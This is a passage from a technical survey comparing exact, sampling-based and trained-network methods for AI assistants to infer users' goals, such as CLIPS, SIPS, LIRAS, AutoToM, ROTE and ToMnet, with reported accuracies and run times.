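Real-time heuristic search saves time by planning only around the user's current situation and keeping the results for the next step. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used it in an assistant called CLIPS, described in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. One of their two tests is a game in which a person wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and a robot helps by fetching keys and opening doors. At each step, the program searches forward from the neighbouring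 situations, examining up to 262,144 possibilities per search. If the shortest route to a gem takes 12 steps, the situation 5 steps along it is 7 steps from the gem, and the program can store that figure too. Later searches start from the stored estimates and stop when they meet a known route.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the planning as close to real time for most steps of the game, but they don't report run times. Search worked less well in their other test, on household tasks, because large search budgets caused unpredictable delays and small ones made the estimates unstable. They replaced the search with a fast formula that counts the items and movements still needed, but they had to derive it by hand for those tasks.

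### Combining instructions with actions

CLIPS treats what the user says as a second source of evidence about the same plan:

P(goal, plan | actions, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(actions | plan) × P(words | plan)

CLIPS assumes that the user has planned what the user and the assistant should each do, and that the user expects the assistant to do its part. This assumption avoids the computation that nested reasoning would require.

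The softmax rule gives the likelihood of the actions. To find the likelihood of the words, the program simulates the plan and picks out the actions a person would probably mention, such as unlocking a door. It then lists the commands the person could give, each covering up to three of those actions in the game and up to four in the household tasks. For each command, a language model estimates the probability that a person giving it would use the user's exact words. The program then averages these estimates, weighting each by the command's probability under the plan.

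In one household problem, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request alone could be for any number of people. The three plates make a dinner for one or two unlikely, and someone expecting four would probably have fetched another plate first. Together, the words and actions suggest that the person wants three forks and three knives.

Only the user's actions count as evidence about the goal. If the assistant's own actions counted too, its inaction so far would raise the probability of goals that need no help.

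Zhi-Xuan and colleagues enumerated the goals in all their experiments to avoid random variation from sampling. The game had four goals, and each household scenario had 6 to 12. In the game, the program also considered four sets of action costs and 33 values of β, which makes 4 × 4 × 33 = 528 combinations. Only the 16 combinations of goal and action costs need separate planning, because β doesn't affect which action is better.

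CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 across 30 game problems, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. In 25 household problems, the figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The averages can't reach 1 because some problems leave the goal open on purpose. The 100 people who tried the game problems, each judging 15, gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and CLIPS's goal probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, scored only 0.29. It often misread the pictures, so its score is weak evidence about how well newer models infer goals.

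The user's instructions helped mainly by letting the assistant infer the goal earlier. In the main tests, the assistant fixed its goal probabilities before it began to help, and a version that saw only the user's actions took 68% longer than CLIPS to complete the game. When the assistant kept updating its probabilities while helping, the actions-only version took 15% longer. An instruction is therefore most valuable when the assistant has little time to watch the user act.

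These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers wrote the problems, the true goal was always on the list of candidate goals, and a simulated user carried out the rest of each task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that enumeration stops working when there are too many possible goals, plans and commands.

### Having a language model write the small model

A handwritten model works only in the situations its designer foresaw. LIRAS, the system presented in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write a new model for each situation. It gives Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a written description and a series of pictures. Gemini first writes the rules of the environment as code, including what each action requires and changes. It then writes a model of the person, with possible goals, action costs and limits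 on what the person can see. Finally, it translates the pictures into the same code, one grid square at a time.

A conventional program then lists every combination of goal, preferences, costs and starting belief, updates each belief according to what the person could have seen, and scores the observed actions. It stores the shortest routes it finds to avoid recomputing them.

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on published experiments and on new versions of the keys-and-gems game. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and observers rate what the student believes and wants. In another, an astronaut's route reveals which terrain is tiring to cross and which packages are worth collecting. The table shows correlations with human ratings for LIRAS, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and Gemini given the same written model but answering without the exact calculation.

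| Inference | LIRAS | o3 | Gemini without exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Student's preferences | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gem, usual rules | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gem, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gem, keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |

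The last column is the best evidence for exact inference. Gemini could write a usable model of the situation but could not reliably reason from it. Adding the exact calculation raised the correlation on every task. The comparison with o3 is more mixed, and newer reasoning models may do better.

In one pair of clips, an explicit model helped LIRAS match people's judgments when the rules changed. The player walks up and then right, ignoring a nearer key on the left. Under the usual rules, people and LIRAS favoured gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for the nearer key. When keys were reusable, a single key on the right could open both doors on the way to gem A, and people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. In a sample answer for that version, o3 scored B at 60 and A at 10.

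It is hard to tell how much time and computation an assistant would need for the writing step. Gemini rewrote its code until a version ran from start to finish, but Ying and colleagues don't report how many attempts, how much time or how many tokens this took. Reading the pictures adds more work, since ten pictures of a 10-by-10 grid contain 1,000 squares. This work is mostly done at the start, but a user with a new problem has to wait for it. The description also had to list the available actions and the size of the grid, which people can often work out for themselves.

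### When the model of the user is wrong

The main objection to exact inference is that a model can work as a program without describing the user correctly, and running the code to the end doesn't reveal the error. If the model is misspecified, calculating its results exactly only makes the assistant confident in wrong conclusions about the user.

The choice of β determines how much a user's mistake shifts the inferred goal. Suppose a user with goal A mistakenly takes a step that is one unit worse than the alternative for A but one unit better for goal B. Under the softmax rule, that step is e^β times as likely under B as under A. The best-fitting models in the three maze experiments used β values of 2.0, 0.5 and 5.0, so a designer could reasonably pick any of these. If A and B start out equally probable, one such mistake makes B 1.6 times as probable as A when β is 0.5, and 148 times as probable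 when β is 5. After two mistakes, the ratios are 2.7 and about 22,000.

CLIPS failed in this way in one of the 30 game problems. The person's actions were inefficient for the true goal, so CLIPS favoured a wrong goal and confidently took the wrong actions. A version that picked a goal at random, in proportion to its probability, sometimes helped in that problem but did worse on average. Because the researchers designed the problems, this single failure can't show how often the same thing would happen with real users.

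Leaving a goal off the list can do more damage than choosing β poorly, because the posterior still sums to one and so gives no sign that a goal is missing. Suppose the programmer in the folder example is deleting the installed packages to copy the project to another computer. That goal isn't in the table, so the table still gives 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30.

Defenders can reply that an explicit model can include uncertainty about the user. CLIPS does this with its 33 values of β and four sets of costs, which allow for careless users and for users who would rather leave more of the work to the robot. In the example with two slips, a program that assigned equal probability to β values of 0.5 and 5 would make B about 10 times as probable as A, instead of 22,000 times. Including this uncertainty takes little computation, but it doesn't prevent every error, since the failure in the game happened with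 all of CLIPS's values in use.

An exact program can also check which kind of model explains the behaviour best. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable each model made all the dots' paths in each experiment. In the first experiment, the changing-goal model made them about 16,000 times as probable as the subgoal model did. In the third, the subgoal model made them more probable, by a factor of about 10²⁵. In all three experiments, the model that best explained the paths also best matched the participants' ratings. An assistant could use the same comparison to replace a poor model of its user, but only with one that a person or a language model has already written.

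A more ambitious reply is to model the mistakes themselves. Zhi-Xuan's *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* describes a program that models people as planners with limited foresight. It is robust to their mistakes, handles hundreds of possible goals and runs faster than real time, but it does so by sampling hypotheses instead of scoring them all.

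## The case for sampling a few hypotheses

An assistant that uses sampling keeps a limited set of weighted guesses about its user and revises them after every action. It can act on the current set at any moment and add or improve guesses when it has time. The designer doesn't have to list every possible goal beforehand, because the assistant can add new guesses while the user works.

### Planning only as far ahead as the user does

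The sampling method in the earlier block-stacking comparison is called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built it on the assumption that people don't plan a whole task in advance. In their model, a person searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out, follows the most promising partial plan, and searches again when that plan ends. The budget averaged 38 situations in most of their tests. An observer who assumes this can also plan in short stretches rather than solve the whole task for every goal before the user has moved.

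SIPS begins by drawing goals from the prior. Each particle holds one goal and, at first, no plan. When a new observation arrives and a particle's plan doesn't cover that moment, the program runs a short search towards the particle's goal and adds the result to the plan. A particle with a six-move plan needs no more searching for six moves.

The program then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given what that particle predicted. In the grid games, it allows for a small error in the observed position, with a standard deviation of 0.25 squares. An observation one square away from the prediction is about 3,000 (e⁸) times less probable than one that matches it, so a single wrong step almost eliminates a plan.

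After a while, a few particles hold nearly all the weight, and the computation spent on the others is wasted. The program detects this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one of ten particles has a weight of 0.7, another has 0.2, and the other eight share the remaining 0.1 equally, the effective sample size is 1.9. That is less than a quarter of the number of particles, so the program resamples, drawing ten new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights.

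Resampling can't bring back a goal that has dropped out of the set, but a further step called rejuvenation can. It proposes changes to individual particles. One kind of change swaps in a goal that seems close to the user's current situation. Another replans from roughly the point where a particle's predictions went wrong. The program accepts or rejects each change at random, favoring changes that explain the observations better.

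This model of the user is most useful when the user's plan fails. In one keys-and-gems game, the player wants the blue gem but spends their only key on the first door without first collecting two other keys they need. This puts the blue gem out of reach, but SIPS still gave it the highest probability of being the goal. An adapted version of Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method returned to rating all three gems equally, because it assumes that the goal is always achievable. A user who has just made an irreversible mistake may need help the most, so an assistant should be able to infer what they were trying to do.

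In a small pilot study with ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, the goal probabilities from SIPS correlated at 0.89 with people's judgments, compared with 0.51 for an exact method that attributes mistakes to random actions. When a player turns around to fetch a second key, the exact method gets little information from the move because it treats backtracking as a random slip, while SIPS treats it as the start of a new plan.

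### Quick to start, slower at each step

Besides block stacking, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues timed SIPS against the same exact-inference baseline, with its advance planning, on three other tasks. The taxi task has 125 possible situations, while the computer-intrusion task has about 10³⁰. The last two columns show how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and three quarters of the user's actions.

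| Task | Method | Start-up | Per step | After ¼ | After ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | SIPS | 13.0 s | 1.80 s | 53% | 67% |
| | Exact | 2.2 s | under 0.01 s | 33% | 92% |
| Keys and gems, 3 goals | SIPS | 3.3 s | 0.70 s | 74% | 74% |
| | Exact | 3,326 s | 0.12 s | 33% | 33% |
| Stacking blocks, 5 goals | SIPS | 20.8 s | 2.46 s | 78% | 91% |
| | Exact | 687 s | 0.27 s | 42% | 56% |
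| Computer intrusion, 20 goals | SIPS | 375 s | 6.60 s | 65% | 87% |
| | Exact | 18,038 s | 0.75 s | 5% | 5% |

The thousandfold drop in start-up time for keys and gems overstates the advantage of SIPS. The exact method had not finished its advance planning after 250,000 iterations, so it gave each gem a probability of 0.33 throughout. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested an exact method that knew which situations would occur. No real assistant could know this, but the test shows how exact inference performs with usable plans. This version took 150 seconds to start, 45 times as long as SIPS rather than 1,000 times. It ranked the true gem first in 44% of cases after a quarter of the actions and 80% after three quarters.

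Exact inference was clearly better in the taxi task. The task has so few situations that exact inference finished planning in about two seconds and then responded almost instantly. It was also more accurate by the end of the trip, although SIPS was more accurate during the first half.

The two programs also ran on different computers and in different programming languages, so small differences in running time mean little. The planner-based method ran on the same machine as SIPS. After three quarters of the actions, it ranked the true goal first at least as often as SIPS in every task. But it took more than 330 seconds per step in the intrusion task, compared with 4 to 12 for SIPS.

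In the keys-and-gems game, exact inference would need about 5,700 steps to make up for its slow start, but the games lasted about 20 steps. Sampling therefore suits an assistant that can't plan before the user arrives. The airline rebooking assistant described earlier has users with the same dozen possible goals every day, so it can plan overnight and then respond faster with exact inference.

Each step also has to be fast enough for the type of conversation. At 0.70 seconds per step, SIPS could keep up with a spoken conversation, though it would use much of the available time. At 2.46 seconds, it would suit typed chat better. These are averages, and a step takes longer when many plans run out at once. The timed runs also used 10 particles per goal and no rejuvenation, whereas the failed-plan examples used 30 per goal and needed rejuvenation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that rejuvenation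 is hard to tune and can add to the run time, so following a user who makes serious mistakes probably takes longer than the times in the table.

Most of the test data came from simulated users, but five people also played the games. Given three quarters of a player's actions, SIPS ranked the player's true goal first 79% of the time in keys and gems and 73% of the time in block stacking. This suggests that the model of limited planning approximates real people at least reasonably well.

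### Proposing goals instead of listing them

SIPS saved time by planning less for each goal, but it still had to consider every goal, with 10 particles for each. This stops working when the goal could be any of 800 words, because it would need 8,000 particles. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended SIPS to generate possible goals from what the user has already achieved. For example, someone who has boiled a kettle may want tea, and someone who has stacked the letters I, N and K may be spelling "pink".

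The proposals come from a simple model of which letters tend to follow one another in English. It usually proposes a way to complete the tower the user has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the model allows for the possibility that the user was moving a block out of the way to reach one underneath. Generating a proposal takes well under a millisecond, but a plausible ending for a word may not fit the user's actions. For example, if the user puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes an unlikely goal, because they would have to take the T off to spell it.

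The program uses inverse planning to filter out such goals. It gives each new proposal this weight:

weight = P(goal) × P(actions | goal) / Q(goal)

Here Q is the probability that the proposal model would suggest that goal. Dividing by Q stops the program from counting a goal as more probable just because the model proposes it often. For example, if two words explain the actions equally well and have the same prior, but the model proposes one of them ten times as often, each copy of that word gets a tenth of the weight of a copy of the other. The program then resamples to the chosen number of particles and merges any duplicates.

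The program must check each new possible goal against everything the user has done so far, which could require a lot of computation in long sessions. In these tests, it avoided most of the extra work by reusing earlier calculations.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the sampling method with the guesses of 100 people, who watched blocks being stacked and typed in as many guesses as they liked. The researchers measured how much each method's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. The sampling method scored 0.33 to 0.36, depending on the number of particles, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for the proposals without filtering. The guesses of two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44. The differences between methods are small, and the researchers tuned the settings on the same guesses, so this is only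 modest evidence that people sample.

The case for filtering is stronger in the scenarios where an obvious guess would be irrational. In one, the user puts M on top of F. People favoured "take" over "make" and "fake", as did exact inference and the sampling method, but the unfiltered proposals did not.

For an assistant, the method's speed matters more than its resemblance to people. The table gives average results on a laptop. The third column shows the probability each method assigned to the true word, and the last column shows how much that probability varied between runs on the same evidence.

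| Method | Time per action | Probability of true word | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only, 50 guesses | 0.003 s | 0.146 | 0.035 |
| Sampling, 2 particles | 0.08 s | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Sampling, 20 particles | 0.44 s | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Sampling, 50 particles | 0.95 s | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Exact | 7.31 s | 0.153 | 0 |
| Sampling, 20 particles, more careful planning | 2.14 s | 0.204 | 0.080 |
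| Exact, more careful planning | 37.95 s | 0.186 | 0 |

Adding particles made the answer more consistent between runs but hardly more accurate. With only two particles, the program could give a word a probability near 1 in one run and leave it out of the next. More careful planning did raise accuracy, because it gave a better estimate of how likely each action was under each goal. Sampling therefore does improve with more time, but whether it becomes more consistent or more accurate depends on how the designer uses that time.

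Sampling was more accurate than exact inference, perhaps because its proposals fitted these puzzles better than the model's prior did. An exact posterior is the best answer only if the model is right, and this model's prior came from general word frequencies. The proposals instead favour words that continue the existing towers. As a result, the program can miss a rare word such as "chump" until the last moment, a problem examined in the section on calibration.

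### Using a language model to propose and score

Language models can generate possible reasons why someone is opening a kitchen cupboard, which a letter model that finishes words can't do. They can also estimate how well each reason fits what the person did. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model for both tasks.

The AutoToM system first uses a language model to extract the events from a story or video description. The model then picks out the few mental variables, such as a belief or a goal, that seem necessary to answer a question about a person, and suggests some possible values for each. It also estimates each probability that Bayes' rule needs, such as how likely someone with a certain belief and goal is to take the observed action. A conventional calculation combines these estimates into a posterior.

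AutoToM scores its choice of variables with this formula:

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is zero when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The constant α sets the penalty for each extra variable, so the system uses a larger model only when it gives a clearer answer.

In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model includes what Kavya might have seen and what she might believe, but not what she does. This model gives each answer a probability of 0.50, and with a penalty of 0.04 its utility is −0.733. AutoToM stops only if the utility is at least −0.693, so it adds her goal and her actions. These suggest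 that she believes the roses are fresh, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to start arranging roses she knew were damaged.

If adding variables doesn't help enough, AutoToM goes back one step in the story and tries again. Easy questions therefore take less computation than hard ones. However, the stopping rule depends on the system's confidence, and a badly chosen model can assign high probability to a wrong answer. The threshold is also low. With a penalty of 0.04, a probability of about 0.64 for one of two answers would have been enough to stop.

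On five theory-of-mind benchmarks, the first version of AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. The gain was largest on questions about long household episodes that combined video and text, where accuracy rose from 44.0% to 75.5%. On BigToM, the set that includes the florist story, accuracy rose only from 82.4% to 86.9%. When the researchers specified the variables by hand, the average was 82.7%, only 1.8 points higher than when AutoToM chose them.

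The NeurIPS version of Zhang and colleagues' *AutoToM* also outperformed large reasoning models. It averaged 82.4%, compared with 73.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini, according to Papernotes' summary. Since o3-mini dates from early 2025, newer models may have narrowed the gap.

AutoToM also saves computation by discarding implausible values before the main calculation. Without this pruning, the first version of AutoToM used 53% more tokens for about the same accuracy. Using every step of the story also took more computation and made the answers less accurate, probably because irrelevant events interfered with the language model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses and can produce inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. The second problem would often arise for an assistant, because different goals, such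 as freeing disk space and tidying a project, can lead to many of the same requests.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues introduced ThoughtTracing in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. The method is closer to SIPS in form. It follows one person through a series of events, generating hypotheses about that person's mental state and weighting them by what it observes. Kim and colleagues designed it for questions such as what someone was thinking, whose answers a program can't check the way it can check whether code runs or a sum is correct.

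### Describing a routine as a short program

People don't always reason about each other's goals. A driver who sees someone step onto a crossing expects them to walk to the other side, without needing to know where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much everyday behaviour follows routines like this, which a short computer program can describe.

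The ROTE method shows a language model some of a person's or robot's past actions and asks for many Python programs that could have produced them. It gives shorter programs a higher prior. Each program always predicts one action, but real behaviour is less regular, so ROTE assigns that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. With five possible actions and an ε of 0.1, a program gives the observed action a probability of 0.9 if it predicted correctly and 0.025 if it didn't. Each time one program is right and another is wrong, the ratio of the first program's probability to the second's is multiplied by 36.

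In one example, a household robot picks up a toy. It might be tidying toys away in the bedroom or putting them on chairs in the living room, and ROTE keeps programs for both. Once the robot places the toy on a chair, ROTE shifts most of the weight to the programs for putting toys on chairs. To predict the robot's next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions in proportion to their weights.

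The main advantage for a live assistant is that a program takes little compute to run once the language model has written it. Systems that reason about goals and beliefs in words may generate thousands of tokens per prediction, according to Jha and colleagues. ROTE can reuse the same program for as long as the routine continues, and sometimes in a new environment.

Jha and colleagues report that ROTE predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, which included AutoToM and a network trained to imitate behaviour. It also predicted how people would play a grid game as accurately as other people did. The test conditions favour ROTE in some of these comparisons. In the main grid-game tests, the behaviour came from ten handwritten programs, and ROTE explains behaviour with programs. The language models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM may depend more than ROTE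 on a strong model because it uses many of the model's probability estimates.

A routine also leaves out some of what an assistant needs to know. The routine "delete the package folder, then reinstall" may predict a programmer's next command perfectly, but it doesn't represent the programmer's mistaken belief that a package is missing. An assistant that relied on it could help the programmer carry out the wrong repair faster.

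### Sharing control of a robot arm

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. The system represents the person's possible goals as particles, which it generates with a language model and reweights using the person's joystick movements.

The language model receives a description of the objects in view and a history of earlier goals. Several calls run in parallel, each suggesting goals such as opening the oven, and the system groups suggestions that mean the same thing. It then estimates whether it has enough suggestions:

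coverage = 1 − (number of goals suggested only once) / (total number of suggestions)

If 20 suggestions include one goal that appears only once, the coverage is 0.95. At that level, the system stops sampling and drops the goal that appeared once. Each remaining goal starts with a weight proportional to how often the model suggested it. The number of particles therefore depends on the scene, and the system keeps more goals when the table is cluttered and fewer once the person has opened the oven.

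For each goal, the system works out how the arm should move next and compares that with the person's joystick input:

P(joystick input | goal) ∝ exp(β × (similarity + 1))

Similarity is 1 when the two movements point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose there are two equally probable goals and β is 1. If the person pushes along the movement for the first goal and at right angles to the movement for the second, the first goal's probability rises to 0.73 after one update and 0.88 after two. The robot starts to help once a goal's probability passes 0.8.

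Even then, the robot contributes only 10% of the combined movement, so the person can easily override a wrong guess. No goal's weight can exceed 0.95, which leaves room for the person to change their mind. If the joystick input points away from the suggested movement for every goal, the system returns full control to the person. The language model can then account for the rejected goals in its next proposals.

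To stay responsive, the system updates the weights continuously from the last second of joystick input, while the language model proposes new goals less often and in the background. The instructions for moving the arm are also short programs that a language model writes in advance, so the robot can retrieve them during a task without waiting for the model to rewrite one.

Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks, with 90 seconds to complete each. They also used the joystick alone and two other assistance systems. One of these, CASPER, commits to a single guess about the goal and then takes over that part of the task. Fu and colleagues found that their system inferred goals more accurately than CASPER and had a higher ratio of time spent helping to time spent on inference. Participants complained that CASPER kept interrupting them with wrong predictions. Eleven of the twelve preferred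 the new system overall.

However, success rates and total times with the new system were similar to those with the joystick alone, though people spent less time steering. The robot's 10% share of the movement may partly explain why people weren't faster, since it limits how much a correct guess can help. In a scene for which the robot had no stored programs, people had to steer through the whole task the first time. By the third attempt, every participant succeeded, because the language model had written new programs based on their earlier movements.

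### Whether repeated model calls are too slow

In *MindZero*, Zhang and colleagues accept that explicitly modeling the user improves accuracy, but they describe methods that do this as slow, computationally demanding and limited by the underlying language model. An assistant that makes many model calls after every action could easily respond too late to help.

The wait depends mostly on how many calls must run one after another, because independent calls can run in parallel. AutoToM needs at least four rounds, in which the language model extracts events, chooses variables, suggests values and estimates probabilities. The commercial chat models mentioned earlier took a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds to show their first text. At that speed, four rounds would take at least 2.2 to 8.2 seconds, and each adjustment to the model would add more. Many users would accept that in typed chat, but it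 is too slow for spoken conversation or for steering a robot. Running calls in parallel doesn't reduce their cost.

The objection is weaker when the language model only proposes hypotheses and ordinary code scores them. The shared-control robot reweights its goals without waiting for a model call, and ROTE can test each new action against programs it already has. Open-ended SIPS doesn't use a language model, and with 20 particles it takes less than half a second per action. A designer could also train a network to propose hypotheses and keep the scoring step to check them.

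Using a smaller language model can sometimes offset the computation added by the extra calls. *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a robot that combines explicit inference about the speaker with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model. It followed unclear spoken instructions better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without that inference. Explicit inference can therefore partly substitute for a larger model, though whether it also saves time depends on the number of calls.

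These designs still have to wait when the user does something that none of the current hypotheses explains, because the language model must propose new ones before the assistant has anything reliable to act on. The shared-control robot handles this by leaving the person in charge, which works because the person was already steering. A coding assistant that has received an instruction can't step back like this, so it would have to ask a question or keep the user waiting.

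## The case for training a network to infer in one pass

Exact inference and sampling both do most of their computation after the user has acted. Amortized inference moves that computation to before the assistant is released, when a developer trains a network on many examples of people or simulated agents pursuing goals. The network learns to infer probable goals from observed actions in one pass.

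The time for a pass depends on the size of the network and the length of its input, and hardly at all on how many goals the user might have or how hard it would be to plan for each of them. A designer with a 200 ms limit can therefore choose a network that stays within it, even for a user whose actions would require a long search by a planner. The hardness results still apply, so a small network is very unlikely to be exact for every possible user. Supporters assume it will be accurate enough for the assistant's actual users.

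### When training pays for itself

Training costs a lot at the start, and each later inference recovers a little of that cost. The break-even count is the number of inferences at which the two balance:

break-even count = training cost ÷ (cost of one slow inference − cost of one fast inference)

Suppose, as an invented example, that training takes 200 hours (720,000 seconds) on one graphics card. On the same card, a sampling method takes 10 seconds per inference and the trained network takes 0.5. The network saves 9.5 seconds each time, so the savings equal the training time after about 76,000 inferences. A service with 1,000 users, each needing 50 inferences a day, would reach that number in a day and a half. A single user would need more than four years. If sampling took only 0.6 seconds, it would take 7.2 million inferences to make up the training time, and if sampling were faster than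 the network, training would never save time.

Some published timings show how much the answer depends on the task. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to copy small Bayesian programs that ask questions and update their probabilities after each answer. In one task, the program learns a simulated user's taste from ten comparisons between films, then recommends a film the user hasn't seen. The most accurate version of the program tracks 200,000 particles and takes 54 seconds per conversation.

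Training the language model on this task took 3.9 hours on two graphics cards, but it also needed 4,000 example conversations, which would take 60 hours to generate at 54 seconds each. If we count all machine time equally and ignore the trained model's running time, the model would make up for this time after about 4,260 conversations, nearly all of them needed to offset generating the examples. Any network that learns by copying a slow method must replace that method at least as many times as it had training examples before it can save time overall.

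In another of the tasks, the program must work out three hidden logic circuits from 18 yes-or-no answers. Exact inference takes 0.003 seconds per puzzle. A language model that writes more than 2,000 tokens per puzzle will never be faster than that, so amortization would not save time on this task.

The break-even count measures total computation, but a designer may care more about how long users wait. Because training happens before any user is waiting, a network can be the only method that answers in time, even if its training uses more computation than the network ever saves.

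### Networks that propose and planners that check

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to amortize theory of mind. They trained a network, ToMnet, to observe simulated agents in small grid worlds and predict what they would do next. They used a network instead of slower planning calculations so that the observer could keep up with an agent it had just met. One part of the network summarises the agent's past episodes, another summarises the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make predictions. For agents that moved at random with fixed tendencies, such as mostly going left, ToMnet's predictions came close to those of an exact Bayesian calculation. It also learned to predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs. However, each agent was alone in its grid, so ToMnet was not required to infer what one agent thought about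 another.

Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) studied that harder problem in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*. In their grid game, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, which gives 45 possible pairs. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but he has to infer from her movements which pair she wants. An observer watches both and infers Bob's intention. When Bob carries a yellow block away from a blue one, he is hindering Alice only if he thinks she wants those two together. The observer therefore has to consider 45 × 2 = 90 combinations of pair and intention, and simulate Bob's reasoning about Alice in each.

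Jha and colleagues use a network to propose a few likely goals for Alice, then a planner to check how well each one explains what happened. Each proposal is weighted as in the open-ended version of SIPS. A bad proposal takes some time to check but has little effect on the answer, because the planner gives it a low weight.

A simulator generates training data by picking a goal for Alice and playing out her moves. From those moves, the network learns to give that goal a high probability. Because the simulator picks the goal, nobody has to label the data. Averaged over many games, this training reduces the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's answer. This divergence becomes infinite if the network gives a possible goal zero probability, so the training pushes the network to give every plausible goal some probability.

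Each level of nested reasoning normally multiplies the computation, and the training procedure avoids some of this by working up from the lowest level. The developers first train a network to make inferences about simple agents. That network speeds up the simulation of agents who reason about the simple ones, and the developers train the next network on those simulations.

With only 6 particles, the method identified Bob's intention about as accurately as exact inference did with all 90 combinations. The network that proposed Alice's goals was right about 17% of the time on its own, compared with 2% for a random guess among 45 pairs. If each try has a 17% chance of proposing the true pair, six independent tries will include it 67% of the time, compared with 13% for six random pairs. The program doesn't always need the exact pair, since several pairs can lead to the same conclusion about Bob.

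Replacing the network's proposals with random ones made the method much less accurate. Jha and colleagues also tested learning alone by training a version of ToMnet to name Bob's intention directly, and this was much less accurate too. Using more than 6 particles barely changed the method's accuracy but brought its probabilities closer to the exact ones.

Their second test involved three cars at a crossing. Drivers can't see round buildings or behind other cars, and a driver who infers that someone else hasn't noticed a car should honk. The observer has to predict each driver's next action. The method needed 9 particles to come close to exact inference, which needed 72. ToMnet's accuracy fell as the cars approached each other, when each driver's choice depended most on what the others had seen, and it never correctly predicted that a driver would honk. For an assistant, an error like this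 could matter more than the average accuracy suggests, because honking is how a driver warns the others.

These comparisons favour the method because the simulated agents used the same kind of planner that scored the hypotheses. The scoring model was therefore correct by design, while ToMnet had to learn everything from examples. Jha and colleagues also measure computation in particles instead of seconds, and their method still runs a planner for each particle. It makes a large search much smaller, but it doesn't reduce the inference to a single pass.

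### Learning from an ideal assistant's guesses

If a program can compute the exact posterior for one task, a network can learn to imitate it and then run without the planner. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried this with a flight-booking assistant in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then finds out which one the user chose. A simulated user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 without the user who has no preferences. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with all 624 equally probable and calculates their new probabilities exactly after each choice.

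Qiu and colleagues made two sets of training conversations, each with ten conversations per user. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations, so many were wrong, especially in early rounds. The researchers trained three language models on each set. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of options. Random guessing would score 33% on flights, and the Bayesian Assistant scored 58% after one round and 81% after five.

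| Model | Training | Flights, after 1 round | Flights, after 5 rounds | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | None | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Correct answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | None | 36 | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Correct answers | 48 | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian Assistant | 57 | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | None | 37 | 37 | 36 | 43 |
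| | Correct answers | 43 | 53 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian Assistant | 55 | 68 | 59 | 69 |

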